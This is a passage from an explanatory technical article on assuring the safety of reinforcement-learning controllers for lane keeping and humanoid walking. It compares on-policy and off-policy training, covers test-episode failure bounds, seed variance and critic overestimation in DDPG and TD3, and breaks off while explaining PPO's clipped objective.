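# Safety assurance of reinforcement learning controllers in robotics and autonomous driving, and what off-policy training changes

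## Learned controllers and the evidence needed to trust them

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. With neural networks, RL can produce controllers for robot arms, walking machines and cars. Such a controller turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second, using thousands or millions of adjustable numbers that no engineer set by hand. Safety assurance, the work of gathering evidence that a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use, developed around software whose rules people wrote.

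RL methods are either on-policy, learning only from fresh data, or off-policy, also reusing old data. It is not obvious whether the choice matters to the person testing the finished controller, partly because published accounts differ on which family needs more data.

### A car that learns to keep its lane

In *A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026), a simulated car learns to steer so that it stays in its lane. At each time step, the program receives the state, which consists of four numbers: the car's distance from the lane centre, the angle between car and lane, the sideways speed, and the rate at which the car is turning. It returns an action, which is a single number, the steering angle. The policy is the function from state to action, in this case a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units and roughly 67,000 adjustable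 numbers. Once engineers install a policy in a machine, it is called the controller.

After each action the simulator computes the reward:

$$r = -2.0\,e_y^2 - 1.0\,e_\psi^2 - 0.05\,\delta^2 - 0.1\,(\delta - \delta_{\text{prev}})^2$$

Here $e_y$ is the distance from the centre in metres, $e_\psi$ is the angle error in radians, and $\delta$ is the steering angle. Every term is a penalty, so the best reward is zero. The first term subtracts 0.5 per step when the car is half a metre off centre and 0.02 when it is ten centimetres off. The last two terms penalize large and jerky steering. An episode is one run of the task. It starts with the car up to 0.4 m off centre and at a slight angle, lasts at most 400 steps, and stops early if the car strays more than 2 m off centre. A transition is the record of one step, containing the state, action, reward and next state.

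The reward on one step is a poor guide to good driving, because a firm correction costs a little now and saves more later. RL methods therefore aim at the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With the discount factor $\gamma$ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its face value.

Actor-critic methods train two functions together: the actor, which is the policy, and the critic, which estimates the return that will follow. The actor shifts towards actions with higher estimates. The critic is trained towards a target, which is the reward for a step plus the critic's own discounted estimate for the next state. For example, if a car receives a reward of −0.5, the next state's estimate is −20 and the discount factor is 0.99, the target is −0.5 + 0.99 × (−20) = −20.3. If the critic's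 estimate for the first state was −25, the update raises it slightly towards −20.3. Only the actor is installed in the car, but the critic's errors can still affect how the car drives because the actor learned from them. Because each target includes another of the critic's estimates, an error at one state can also spread to neighbouring states.

### Fresh data and old data

On-policy training improves the same policy that is driving. The most widely used on-policy algorithm for robots in simulation is PPO (proximal policy optimization). It lets the current policy drive for a batch of steps, makes a few training passes over that batch, discards it, and repeats with the updated policy. *BLIP-FusePPO* (2025) applies PPO to lane keeping with cameras and a laser scanner. Its actor sets both steering and speed, and its critic estimates the value of a state independent of any particular action.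 The method compares the rewards that the current policy collects with the critic's predictions. It discards old batches because rewards from an earlier policy that behaved differently would distort that comparison.

Off-policy training can also learn from data produced by older versions of the policy or by entirely different controllers. The simulated lane keeper with the four-number state uses an off-policy algorithm, SAC (soft actor-critic), which rewards some randomness in the actions as well as good driving. It keeps past transitions in a replay buffer and draws 256 of them at random for each update. This works because SAC's critic takes both the state and the action as inputs. A transition records that a certain steering angle, in a certain state, led to a certain next state and reward, and that remains true whichever controller was steering. When the program computes the target, the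 current actor supplies the next action, so an old transition can improve a new policy. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that the data may even come from a human demonstrator or a conventional controller, but that off-policy methods are more complex and can be less stable to train. The instability tends to start in states that appear rarely in the buffer, where the critic has to extrapolate.

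### Which family needs more data

A method is more sample-efficient if it needs less interaction with the machine or simulator to reach a given performance. Off-policy methods are generally known for being more sample-efficient than on-policy ones, but the opposite claim also appears in print. Hossny, Iskander and colleagues (2020), in *Refined Continuous Control of DDPG Actors via Parametrised Activation*, write that perhaps the most critical challenge for DDPG, an early off-policy actor-critic algorithm, "and off-policy agents in general, is its sample inefficiency". They explain that the actor follows a critic that is still changing, so an unusual episode can disrupt the policy and make training take many more episodes. This instability is real, but their experiments compare DDPG only with a modified version of itself, so they cannot show that off-policy training needs more data than on-policy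 training.

However, *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) directly compared PPO and SAC on 18 simulated control tasks, with six seeds each. (A seed fixes the random choices of a training run.) SAC generally reached strong performance with fewer interactions, though the final performance of both methods varied by task. For real robots, *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) reports that the gain from keeping and reusing past data is often an order of magnitude.

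The confusion may come partly from the DDPG paper. In *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) judged TRPO, an on-policy forerunner of PPO, to be "significantly less data efficient", but they said this in their review of related work and did not test it against DDPG. They also named the large number of training episodes as DDPG's most notable limitation, one it shares with most methods that learn no model of the machine's physics. The two statements are compatible because off-policy methods usually need less interaction than on-policy ones, but both need a great deal. DDPG solved nearly all of its tasks within 2.5 million steps. For a car that steers 20 times a second, that would be about 35 hours of continuous driving, and the car would drive badly for much of that time.

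Methods can rank differently by how much interaction they need, how much computation their updates take, and how much time elapses during training. Elapsed time depends on the first two and on how many simulators run in parallel. Replay uses more computation to reduce the interaction needed. The replay ratio measures the extent of this trade as the average number of times each collected transition is used in training. If the SAC lane keeper makes one update of 256 transitions for every new step, its replay ratio is about 256. Making more updates per step gets more learning from each metre driven, but *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* warns that it can amplify the critic's errors.

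PPO needs many interactions, so it is usually trained in many simulators in parallel. Hamed and colleagues ran PPO on 2,048 simulated copies of each task and SAC on one. Divided among 2,048 simulators, 2.5 million steps come to about 1,200 each, or one minute of simulated driving at 20 steps a second. PPO often reached a good policy in less wall-clock time than SAC, despite using more interactions.

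That result depends on the set-up as much as on the algorithms. In *FlashSAC*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a variant of SAC on 1,024 parallel simulators with far fewer updates, and cut the training time for humanoid walking from hours to minutes. In *SpeedAug* (2025), which tested a way to make robot policies work faster, off-policy fine-tuning needed fewer samples than the on-policy method but took about as long in simulation because of its many critic updates. The paper mainly reports on-policy results in simulation and uses the off-policy method for real robots, where samples are harder to collect. This fits the advice in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) to choose a method according to whether fresh interaction or elapsed time is scarcer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly recommends reporting environment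 steps, replay ratio and training time separately.

### Checking a controller that has no written rules

The developer bears all three burdens. An assessor asks what the finished controller will do, and the field has established terms for describing that.

Verification checks whether a system meets its written requirements, while validation checks whether those requirements are the right ones for the real task. For the lane keeper, verification might test the requirement "stay within half a metre of the centre", and validation would check whether half a metre is close enough when a lorry is in the next lane. Both depend on the operational design domain, the stated conditions (such as roads, speeds, weather and loads) in which the system is meant to work. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues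 (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, describe certification as establishing reliability and safety through a clear standard that an independent authority can assess.

In conventional assurance, reviewers trace requirements to the code that implements them. They can find the lines that limit the steering angle, read them, and test them. Tambon and colleagues explain that with machine learning, the specification is in the data and the training process instead of the code. No group of the lane keeper's 67,000 numbers corresponds to "stay in the lane". Conventional software testing also measures how much of the code the tests have run, but this doesn't help much here because the program that evaluates a network of this kind has almost no branches, so a single drive runs nearly all of it.

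A written reward function is not a substitute for requirements, because it weighs outcomes against each other without forbidding any. Under the lane keeper's formula, a car that a crosswind holds 0.8 m off centre for 400 steps accumulates a penalty of 512. Drifting steadily out to 2 m over 20 steps adds up to only about 83, after which the episode ends and the penalties stop. Discounting at 0.99 reduces the 512 to about 126, but leaving the lane still incurs the smaller penalty. A well-trained policy would normally steer back to the centre and incur less than either, so the flaw may never show, but the formula still does not contain the rule "never leave the lane". *BLIP-FusePPO* instead rewards the car for being near the centre and adds a penalty when an episode ends badly. That closes this particular loophole, but leaving the lane is still penalised rather than forbidden.

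The US Federal Aviation Administration has proposed a more general set of properties as an alternative to its usual software standard. Two of them, as Tambon and colleagues report them, roughly match validation and verification. "Intent" requires the defined behaviour to be correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour, and "correctness" requires the implementation to match the defined behaviour in foreseeable conditions. Intent is hard to show for a learned controller, because the developer defined a reward and left the behaviour to training. An assessor can write requirements afterwards and test the controller against them. But the controller wasn't built from those requirements, so there is no design to inspect, and the assessor has to rely heavily on the tests.

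### What a clean test record proves

Suppose that a fixed controller fails in each test episode with probability $p$, and that the episodes are independent. The chance of $n$ episodes without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 per cent and solve:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

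For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a controller completes $n$ test episodes without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is $3/n$. If the true rate were higher, $n$ episodes without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has shown. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to such evidence, recommends the rule for samples above 30. When a study reports no cases, the guide recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they followed and for how long. The first question applies directly to robots, because a lane-keeping test that records only departures beyond 2 m will leave out near misses at 1.9 m.

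Hossny and colleagues ran 1,200 test episodes per task, 200 for each of six trained models. They measured reward, not failures, but if one model had completed its 200 episodes without a fall, the bound on its failure rate would have been 3/200, or 1.5 per cent. If all 1,200 episodes had been free of falls, pooling them would give a bound of 0.25 per cent, but that figure describes a model picked at random from the six, so one bad model could go unnoticed among five good ones. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 episodes takes 30,000 episodes without a failure. For the lane keeper, a full episode lasts 20 seconds at 20 steps a second, so that is about a week of non-stop driving. If engineers retrain the controller after a failure, the count for the new version starts again at zero.

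The formula does not depend on how the controller learned, so two hundred episodes without a failure support the same 1.5 per cent bound on the failure rate whether SAC or PPO produced the policy. An off-policy method saves training data but needs just as many test episodes. The episodes in its replay buffer cannot count as tests, because earlier versions of the policy generated them, often with deliberate randomness in the actions.

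Each step within a run depends on the one before, so the unit to count is the episode, and 200 episodes of 400 steps are 200 trials, not 80,000. Even whole episodes can fail to be independent. If the controller and simulator are both deterministic, two runs from the same starting state will be identical. In their robustness tests, Hamed and colleagues drew 15 variations of each task's physics (masses, friction, motor strength and so on) and averaged 10 episodes in each, which makes 150 episodes but only 15 draws of the physics. If a failure depended mainly on the physics, such as a heavy body with weak motors, seeing no failures would bound the failure rate at about 18 per cent, rather than the 2 per cent calculated from 150 independent trials.

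The bound also holds only for the conditions that the test episodes sample. The SAC lane keeper's evaluation episodes start in the same range as its training episodes, at most 0.4 m off centre, so no number of clean episodes from that range would show what happens when a gust pushes the car a metre off centre. For the bound to apply to the operational design domain, the tests have to sample its roads, speeds and weather about as often as the car will meet them, and simulated tests also need accurate physics. The tests also have to come after the choice of controller. Hamed and colleagues reported their robustness results for the best of the training runs, which is reasonable for comparing what algorithms can achieve. But those results are weak evidence of what the next training run would produce, since changing the seed alone can give a different controller. Hossny and colleagues also kept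 the best model from each seed, but then tested those models on episodes with new random seeds, which is the order an assessor needs.

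## How DDPG was first tested and what replication found

The effect of the seed is easy to see in DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in 2015. Within two years, other researchers had retrained it on some of the standard simulated tasks with different seeds, settings and code, and the scores varied widely. Wayve later used DDPG to train a real car, and the newer methods TD3 and SAC keep much of its design.

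### How the algorithm works

DDPG extends DQN (deep Q-network), a program that learned to play Atari games by estimating the return of every available move and choosing the move with the highest estimate. This works when there are few moves. A robot arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint has $3^7 = 2{,}187$ possible actions, and smooth movement needs much finer settings. DDPG avoids comparing every action by training an actor, $\mu(s)$, that outputs the action directly. Its critic, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the actor from then on.

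At each step the actor computes an action and the program adds noise to it:

$$a_t = \mu(s_t) + \mathcal{N}_t$$

The actor is deterministic, so it always gives the same action in the same state and would rarely try anything new without added noise. Lillicrap and colleagues used noise that drifts over several steps, because a heavy limb hardly responds to a brief jolt.

The program stores the resulting transition $(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$ in a replay buffer that holds a million of them, and discards the oldest once the buffer is full. It then draws a minibatch of 64 transitions at random. Consecutive moments of a drive look much alike, and a random draw from a large buffer gives the networks more varied examples. For each transition $i$ in the minibatch, the program computes a target:

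$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q'(s_{i+1}, \mu'(s_{i+1}))$$

The primes mark slowly changing copies of the critic and the actor, known as target networks. The trained critic then shifts to reduce its average squared distance from the $N = 64$ targets:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(y_i - Q(s_i, a_i)\big)^2$$

The actor, whose adjustable numbers are $\theta^\mu$, follows this gradient:

$$\nabla_{\theta^\mu} J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla_a Q(s_i, a)\big|_{a=\mu(s_i)}\; \nabla_{\theta^\mu}\mu(s_i)$$

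The first factor is how much the critic's estimate changes when the action changes slightly. The second is how much the action changes when each of the actor's parameters changes slightly. If steering slightly further left raises the estimate, the update makes the actor steer slightly further left in that state.

Last, the target networks move a little towards the trained ones:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta + (1-\tau)\theta'$$

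With $\tau = 0.001$, each target network moves a thousandth of the way toward the network it copies at each update, so it would take about 700 updates to halve its distance from a network that did not change. Without target networks, every correction to the critic would also change the target it is trained to match, and the estimates can diverge. When Lillicrap and colleagues removed the target networks, learning was very poor in many tasks.

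The published settings also included a discount factor of 0.99 and hidden layers of 400 and 300 units (about 130,000 parameters). Training on one minibatch of 64 per step gives a replay ratio of about 64. Lillicrap and colleagues used the same settings for every physics task that took joint angles and positions as input, which was a strength because an algorithm that needs retuning for each machine is harder to evaluate.

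### The 2015 experiments

The researchers tested DDPG on 26 simulated physics tasks, such as balancing a pole, gripping a block and walking on two legs, and on a racing game called TORCS. In each, the program learned either from a short list of numbers (angles, positions, speeds) or from small camera images. Each version of a task had five training runs of at most 2.5 million steps. The researchers periodically tested the policy with the exploration noise switched off, which is the right way to test it because a manufacturer would install it that way.

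For the physics tasks, Lillicrap and colleagues rescaled the returns so that a policy choosing random actions scored 0 and a planning program scored 1. The planner had full access to the simulator's equations but looked ahead only 250 to 600 milliseconds, so DDPG could beat it. DDPG averaged 1.31 on one running task. The scale is useful for comparing tasks but is a poor measure of safety, because a score of 0.9 could come from a slightly slow walk or from a good walk with occasional falls.

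The results include both the average over the five runs and the best score observed. Here are some of them for the numerical inputs:

| Task | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Walking on two legs | 0.71 | 1.57 |
| Hitting a ball to a target with a seven-joint arm | 0.30 | 1.74 |
| Balancing two poles joined end to end | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| TORCS (raw score) | −393 | 1,840 |

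The gap between the average and best scores is small for the easy balancing task and very large for TORCS. The game rewarded speed along the track and subtracted a point for each collision. Some runs produced a driver that could complete a lap, and others never learned to drive sensibly. If the best score came from one run, the other four must have averaged about −950. Results with camera images were almost the same, with an average of −402 and a best score of 1,876.

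Comparing algorithms by their best scores can even favor the less dependable one. Lillicrap and colleagues also ran an older version of the algorithm that had a replay buffer but no target networks. In TORCS its average score was −911, far worse than DDPG's, but its best score was 1,962, higher than either of DDPG's best scores.

The researchers also checked the critic by comparing its estimates after training with the returns the policy collected in test episodes. In simple tasks such as the pendulum, the estimates were accurate and had no consistent bias. In harder tasks they were less accurate, but the policies were often still good. An actor can do well with a poor critic as long as the critic ranks nearby actions correctly. An assessor therefore can't use the critic's estimates to determine a controller's expected performance, even when the controller works.

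### Two averages of the same algorithm

In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017), Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues retrained DDPG and TRPO, the on-policy forerunner of PPO, on two simulated robots. Half-Cheetah is a two-legged runner with fairly stable dynamics, and Hopper is a single leg that falls over easily. The researchers varied one setting at a time and ran each variation five times. Their results contradicted some published advice. For example, earlier papers had multiplied DDPG's rewards by 0.1 to stabilize training, but on Half-Cheetah the unscaled rewards gave much higher returns.

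Islam and colleagues then took the best settings, trained ten times changing only the seed, and randomly split the runs into two groups of five. For TRPO on Half-Cheetah, the two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016. (A p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference.) On Hopper, the gap was not significant. DDPG's two averages also differed, and they could not get stable results from it on either robot, even after tuning.

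This result comes from one split of ten runs into two groups of five, so it shows that five runs can mislead but not how often they do. There are 126 such splits, and a test with the usual 5 per cent threshold should flag about six of them even when only the seed differs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017), which has three of the same authors, reports identical test statistics for TRPO on Half-Cheetah, so the two papers provide only one demonstration. TRPO is an on-policy method, so the problem is not limited to methods that use replay.

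Henderson and colleagues compared DDPG, TRPO, PPO and ACKTR, again with five seeds each, and tested several public implementations of individual algorithms. With the same network sizes and settings, three DDPG codebases reached average returns of 4,198, 2,771 and 1,573 on Half-Cheetah. Three TRPO codebases reached 1,939, 834 and 205. Small choices that papers often leave out, such as how the program updates the critic, can therefore matter more than the choice of algorithm. A safety assessor who reads "DDPG" in a technical file learns very little about how the controller was trained unless the file also includes the exact code and settings.

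The ranking of the four algorithms also varied by task. On Half-Cheetah, DDPG had the highest average, 5,037, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3,664 to 6,574. On Hopper it had the lowest, 1,632 (607 to 2,370), while PPO averaged 2,715 (2,589 to 2,847). DDPG's interval was wider than PPO's on all four robots. Henderson and colleagues attribute DDPG's trouble on Hopper partly to off-policy learning, because exploration noise makes an unstable robot fall and the critic then has to learn from many failed attempts. That is plausible, but PPO also explores with random actions, and the experiment did not isolate the cause.

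A controller could also get a high return without doing the task. A simulated swimmer could reach a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, which looks like success on a learning curve. Henderson and colleagues recommended showing the behaviour alongside the scores.

### How many seeds are enough

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, gave another example of how five runs can mislead. They compared two algorithms that in fact perform equally well on Half-Cheetah, using five seeds for each. One appeared to be better, with a p-value of 0.031, and a second test estimated its advantage at between 259 and 1,564 points.

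The same researchers measured how often such false alarms happen with a larger sample in *GEP-PG* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018). They trained DDPG 40 times on each of two tasks and compared randomly chosen sets of 20 runs, repeating the draw 1,000 times. At most about 5 per cent of the comparisons showed a difference, and most of the tests showed none. A test with a 5 per cent threshold should produce about that many false alarms, so using 20 seeds largely removes the effect that Islam and colleagues demonstrated.

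Running 20 seeds makes the average reliable but doesn't reduce the variation between individual runs. In the same paper, DDPG's final return on Half-Cheetah averaged 3,596 with a standard deviation of 1,102. The average of 20 such runs has a standard error of about 250, while a single run can easily land 1,000 points from the average. The average may be enough for a researcher comparing algorithms, but a company that installs the result of one run is exposed to the full variation between runs.

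The number of runs also depends on the size of the difference that a researcher wants to detect. For two algorithms with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs and a true difference $\Delta$, the usual formula is

$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs per algorithm, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent level. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to using RL to refine models that have already had other training, applies this formula to its own runs. With a standard deviation of 0.05, a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds per arm and a gain of 2 points takes about 99. For DDPG's scatter on Half-Cheetah, detecting a 10 per cent improvement would take about 150 runs of each version. A developer who retrains once after changing the reward, and sees the score go up by 10 per cent, has learned very little about the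 change.

### Why the critic overestimates and how TD3 corrects it

Some of DDPG's instability has a known cause. Suppose that three steering angles are equally good in some state, each with a true return of −20, and that the critic estimates them at −22, −20 and −18. The errors average zero. But the actor moves towards the angle with the highest estimate, so the value that enters the next target is −18, which is 2 too high. In general, if $\epsilon$ is an error that averages zero,

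$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a}\big(Q(s,a)+\epsilon\big)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_{a} Q(s,a)$$

Choosing the action with the highest estimated value favors actions whose values are overestimated. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved that a similar bias arises in DDPG under some basic assumptions, even though DDPG never computes the maximum and only adjusts its actor gradually toward actions with higher critic estimates.

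The bias can then build up, because each target contains another estimate. If every update leaves an error of the same sign and size $\delta$, the errors along the rest of the episode add up to as much as $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. At a discount factor of 0.99, this is $100\,\delta$, so an error of 0.05 per step can become an error of 5 in the estimated return. The critic can then assign a high value to a bad state, which leads the actor to steer towards it while the critic keeps learning from its own inflated estimates.

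Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether DDPG's critic overestimates returns on Hopper and on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared them with the actual discounted returns of 1,000 episodes that started from states in the replay buffer. The estimates were clearly too high. This is consistent with the 2015 results, in which Lillicrap and colleagues found accurate estimates only in simpler tasks. The bias comes from training the actor to choose actions that the critic scores highly, and replay adds to it when those actions are rare in the buffer. PPO largely avoids this bias because its critic estimates the value of states and its actor isn't trained to maximise the critic's estimates.

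TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) makes three changes. It trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in the target. It updates the actor only once for every two critic updates, so that the critics have time to settle. And it adds a little random noise, $\epsilon$, to the action inside the target, so that an action cannot score well merely because it sits on a narrow peak in the critic's estimates:

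$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q'_i\big(s',\, \mu'(s') + \epsilon\big)$$

If one critic estimates an action's value at −18 and the other at −21, the target uses −21. The lower estimate may be too low, but Fujimoto and colleagues argue that underestimating does less harm than overestimating, because the actor avoids actions with low estimates, so the error spreads less.

"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" reports tests of TD3 with ten seeds per task and a million steps per run. The table gives average returns at the end of training. The first column is DDPG with the same network and settings as TD3, and the second is TD3 without the rule of taking the lower of two value estimates.

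| Task | DDPG, TD3's settings | TD3 without the lower-estimate rule | Full TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 8,401 | 9,793 | 9,533 |
| Hopper | 1,062 | 1,837 | 3,305 |
| Walker2d | 2,362 | 2,579 | 4,565 |
| Ant (four-legged) | 564 | 850 | 4,185 |

The lower-estimate rule raised the return on Ant almost fivefold but made no useful difference on Half-Cheetah. Most of the gain on Half-Cheetah came from the settings, since an earlier DDPG implementation scored only 3,163. Overestimation was a serious problem in three of the four tasks, but it doesn't explain every bad DDPG result.

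*Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that TD3's correction, taking the lower of two estimates, makes its critics underestimate, as Fujimoto and colleagues had expected. Because a DDPG critic may overestimate returns and a TD3 critic may underestimate them, neither can replace test episodes. TD3's results also varied between runs. On Ant, its highest average return during training was 4,372, with a standard deviation of 1,000.

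### From confidence intervals to measures of spread

Many researchers responded to the replication studies by adding confidence intervals to their papers. A confidence interval shows how precisely the average has been estimated, so it shrinks as the number of runs grows. A tolerance interval shows where a stated share of the runs fall, such as the middle 90 per cent, and it approaches a fixed width as runs are added. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates why the difference matters using 50 runs of DQN on a task in which a weak car has to climb a hill, where none of the 50 trained agents performed at the average level.

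Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed separately measuring variation over time within a training run, between training runs, and between repeated tests of one finished policy. For each, they measured the spread as the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the tail as the average result among the worst cases, known as conditional value at risk. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) still uses similar measures for programs that defend computer networks.

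Researchers often summarise results across tasks with the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), for example, report it with 95 per cent confidence intervals over ten seeds per task in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It works well for comparing algorithms because one extreme run can't distort it, but it is a poor measure of safety because the runs it drops include the worst ones.

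For *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. They measured the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs' scores, as a percentage of the possible range. Only about a third of the score distributions were compatible with a normal distribution. Some had two peaks, one for runs that learned the task and one for runs that did not. In a pendulum swing-up task, about 30 per cent of the PPO runs failed, and a band of one standard deviation around the average did not reach the cluster of failed runs.

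If 30 per cent of runs fail, there is a 17 per cent chance that a study with five seeds will have no failed runs. A study that reports only the best of its five runs would show a success more than 99 per cent of the time. With 20 seeds, the chance of having no failed runs falls below one in a thousand.

### Whether off-policy training varies more

Tanaka and Mahmood found that SAC generally varied less than PPO. On the 21 tasks that allowed a fair comparison, the average spread was about 29 per cent of the score range for PPO and 20 per cent for SAC, although PPO had ten times as many steps. Two other methods, TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, which learn a model of the task and plan with it, averaged about 12 and 18 per cent. All four were well above the 5 per cent that the researchers consider reasonable, a figure they took from the largest spread in their tests of ordinary supervised learning.

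These results seem to contradict Henderson and colleagues, who found wider intervals for DDPG than for PPO. But SAC is a different algorithm from DDPG and uses paired critics, as TD3 does. Chan and colleagues also found large differences among off-policy algorithms. They ran DDPG, TD3, SAC, PPO and an older on-policy method 30 times per task. TD3 and SAC had the best median performance and were similar to each other, but SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure taken during training.

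The comparison between PPO and SAC also has limits. Tanaka and Mahmood used one simulator per run, whereas robotics engineers usually train PPO on thousands of simulated copies at once, which may change PPO's spread. Their main score averages returns over all of training, so it doesn't separate slow learning from poor final behaviour, though the ranking was the same over the last 100,000 steps alone. The spread also depended on details of the networks, since rescaling the signals inside them narrowed PPO's spread considerably but left SAC's mostly unchanged.

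*Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step* (2023) compared one, eight and 32 rounds of replay per step in a small experiment. More replay narrowed the spread between runs and improved the worst of them. With a less stable critic, however, more updates per step can amplify its errors. Together, these studies give an assessor no reason to expect more variation from a controller just because it was trained off-policy. The algorithm, code and task are much better guides to how much variation to expect.

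### Judging one controller

Benchmark studies evaluate an algorithm, but an assessor has to judge one trained controller, whose parameters were fixed by a single training run. If $p_k$ is the failure rate of the controller trained with seed $k$, a benchmark estimates the average of $p_k$ over many seeds, while the assessor needs $p_k$ for the controller that goes into the machine. These can differ greatly. If nine controllers fail once in 10,000 episodes and a tenth fails once in ten, the average is about one in 100. That overstates the failure rate of the nine good controllers by a factor of about 100 and understates that of the bad one by a factor of about ten. Training with more seeds would make the average more precise, but it would not tell the assessor the failure rate of a particular controller.

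The two purposes also call for dividing test episodes differently. Fujimoto and colleagues averaged ten episodes for each run at each evaluation, which is reasonable for comparing ten runs of several algorithms. But ten episodes without a fall would only lower the upper bound on one controller's failure rate to 26 per cent. Running all 100 episodes on that controller without a fall would lower the bound to about 3 per cent, but leave the other nine untested.

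Chan and colleagues tested the final policy from each run 30 times. TD3 and SAC had the best median performance but ranked relatively poorly for consistency across these repeated tests. *Beyond Expected Return* (2023) treats this spread in one policy's returns as a separate criterion from the average. For a machine that people rely on, a slightly lower average may be acceptable if it means fewer very bad episodes.

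Repeated tests also help to show whether two controllers really differ. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), which trained a low-cost robot arm to imitate human demonstrations, four seeds of one model succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7 of ten attempts. An arm with a true success rate of 50 per cent would score from 2 to 8 about 98 per cent of the time, so luck can explain much of a gap like this. The study tested for this and found that the model's seeds differed by more than chance would explain, mainly in whether the arm started moving at all. For another model, the differences between seeds with the same amount of training data were no larger than chance would produce.

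Variation between runs still matters to the developer, who has to find a good controller among them. Islam and colleagues complained that some public code searched for the best random seed. Such a search makes a comparison of algorithms misleading because it presents a lucky run as typical. But a developer building a product can legitimately train 20 controllers and install one, ideally chosen by failure rate instead of reward, as long as the final tests use fresh episodes.

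This variation matters each time the developer retrains, because the new controller is another draw from the same distribution. Even controllers with similar returns can behave differently. Hussing and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah three times with an off-policy method and found that one version started with a small hop, another started by walking, and the third hopped and then made a larger jump. They point out that this makes safety validation unreliable, since an apparent improvement may come from the new seed rather than the developer's change.

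Hussing and colleagues' remedy, QED, makes the policy more random in states where two critics disagree, which keeps separate runs from committing early to different habits. Across 18 tasks, it reduced the differences between runs by about a factor of 100, with little or no loss of return at moderate settings. At the strictest setting, the return fell by about 5 per cent for one base algorithm and by more than 10 per cent for another. If retrained controllers were that similar, some test evidence might carry over from one version to the next. But they measured similarity as an average over the states that the policies usually visit, and a rare dangerous state has almost no effect on that average.

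## Humanoid walking trained with PPO and with off-policy methods

Training a walking controller for a humanoid robot usually took hours until 2025, when researchers cut the time to minutes with off-policy methods. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) adapted TD3 to learn from many simulators at once. Later that year, in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, they trained full-body controllers with FastTD3 and FastSAC, a version of SAC adapted in the same way. Both papers compare their methods with PPO on the same simulated robots.

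The robots are the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. A walking controller receives the robot's joint angles and speeds, the tilt and rotation of its body, and a commanded walking velocity. In Kim and colleagues' FlashSAC set-up, the walking controller outputs a target angle for each of the G1's 29 joints 50 times a second, and a simpler controller converts those targets into motor torques.

### How PPO learns from a batch

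In each round of training, PPO first runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps. At each step the policy outputs a probability distribution over actions, and PPO samples one action and records how likely it was. PPO then computes each action's advantage $A_t$, which measures how much better the outcome was than the critic had predicted.

The update should make actions with a positive advantage more likely. To measure the change, PPO divides an action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the policy that collected the data:

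$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

It then maximises a clipped objective:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big]$$

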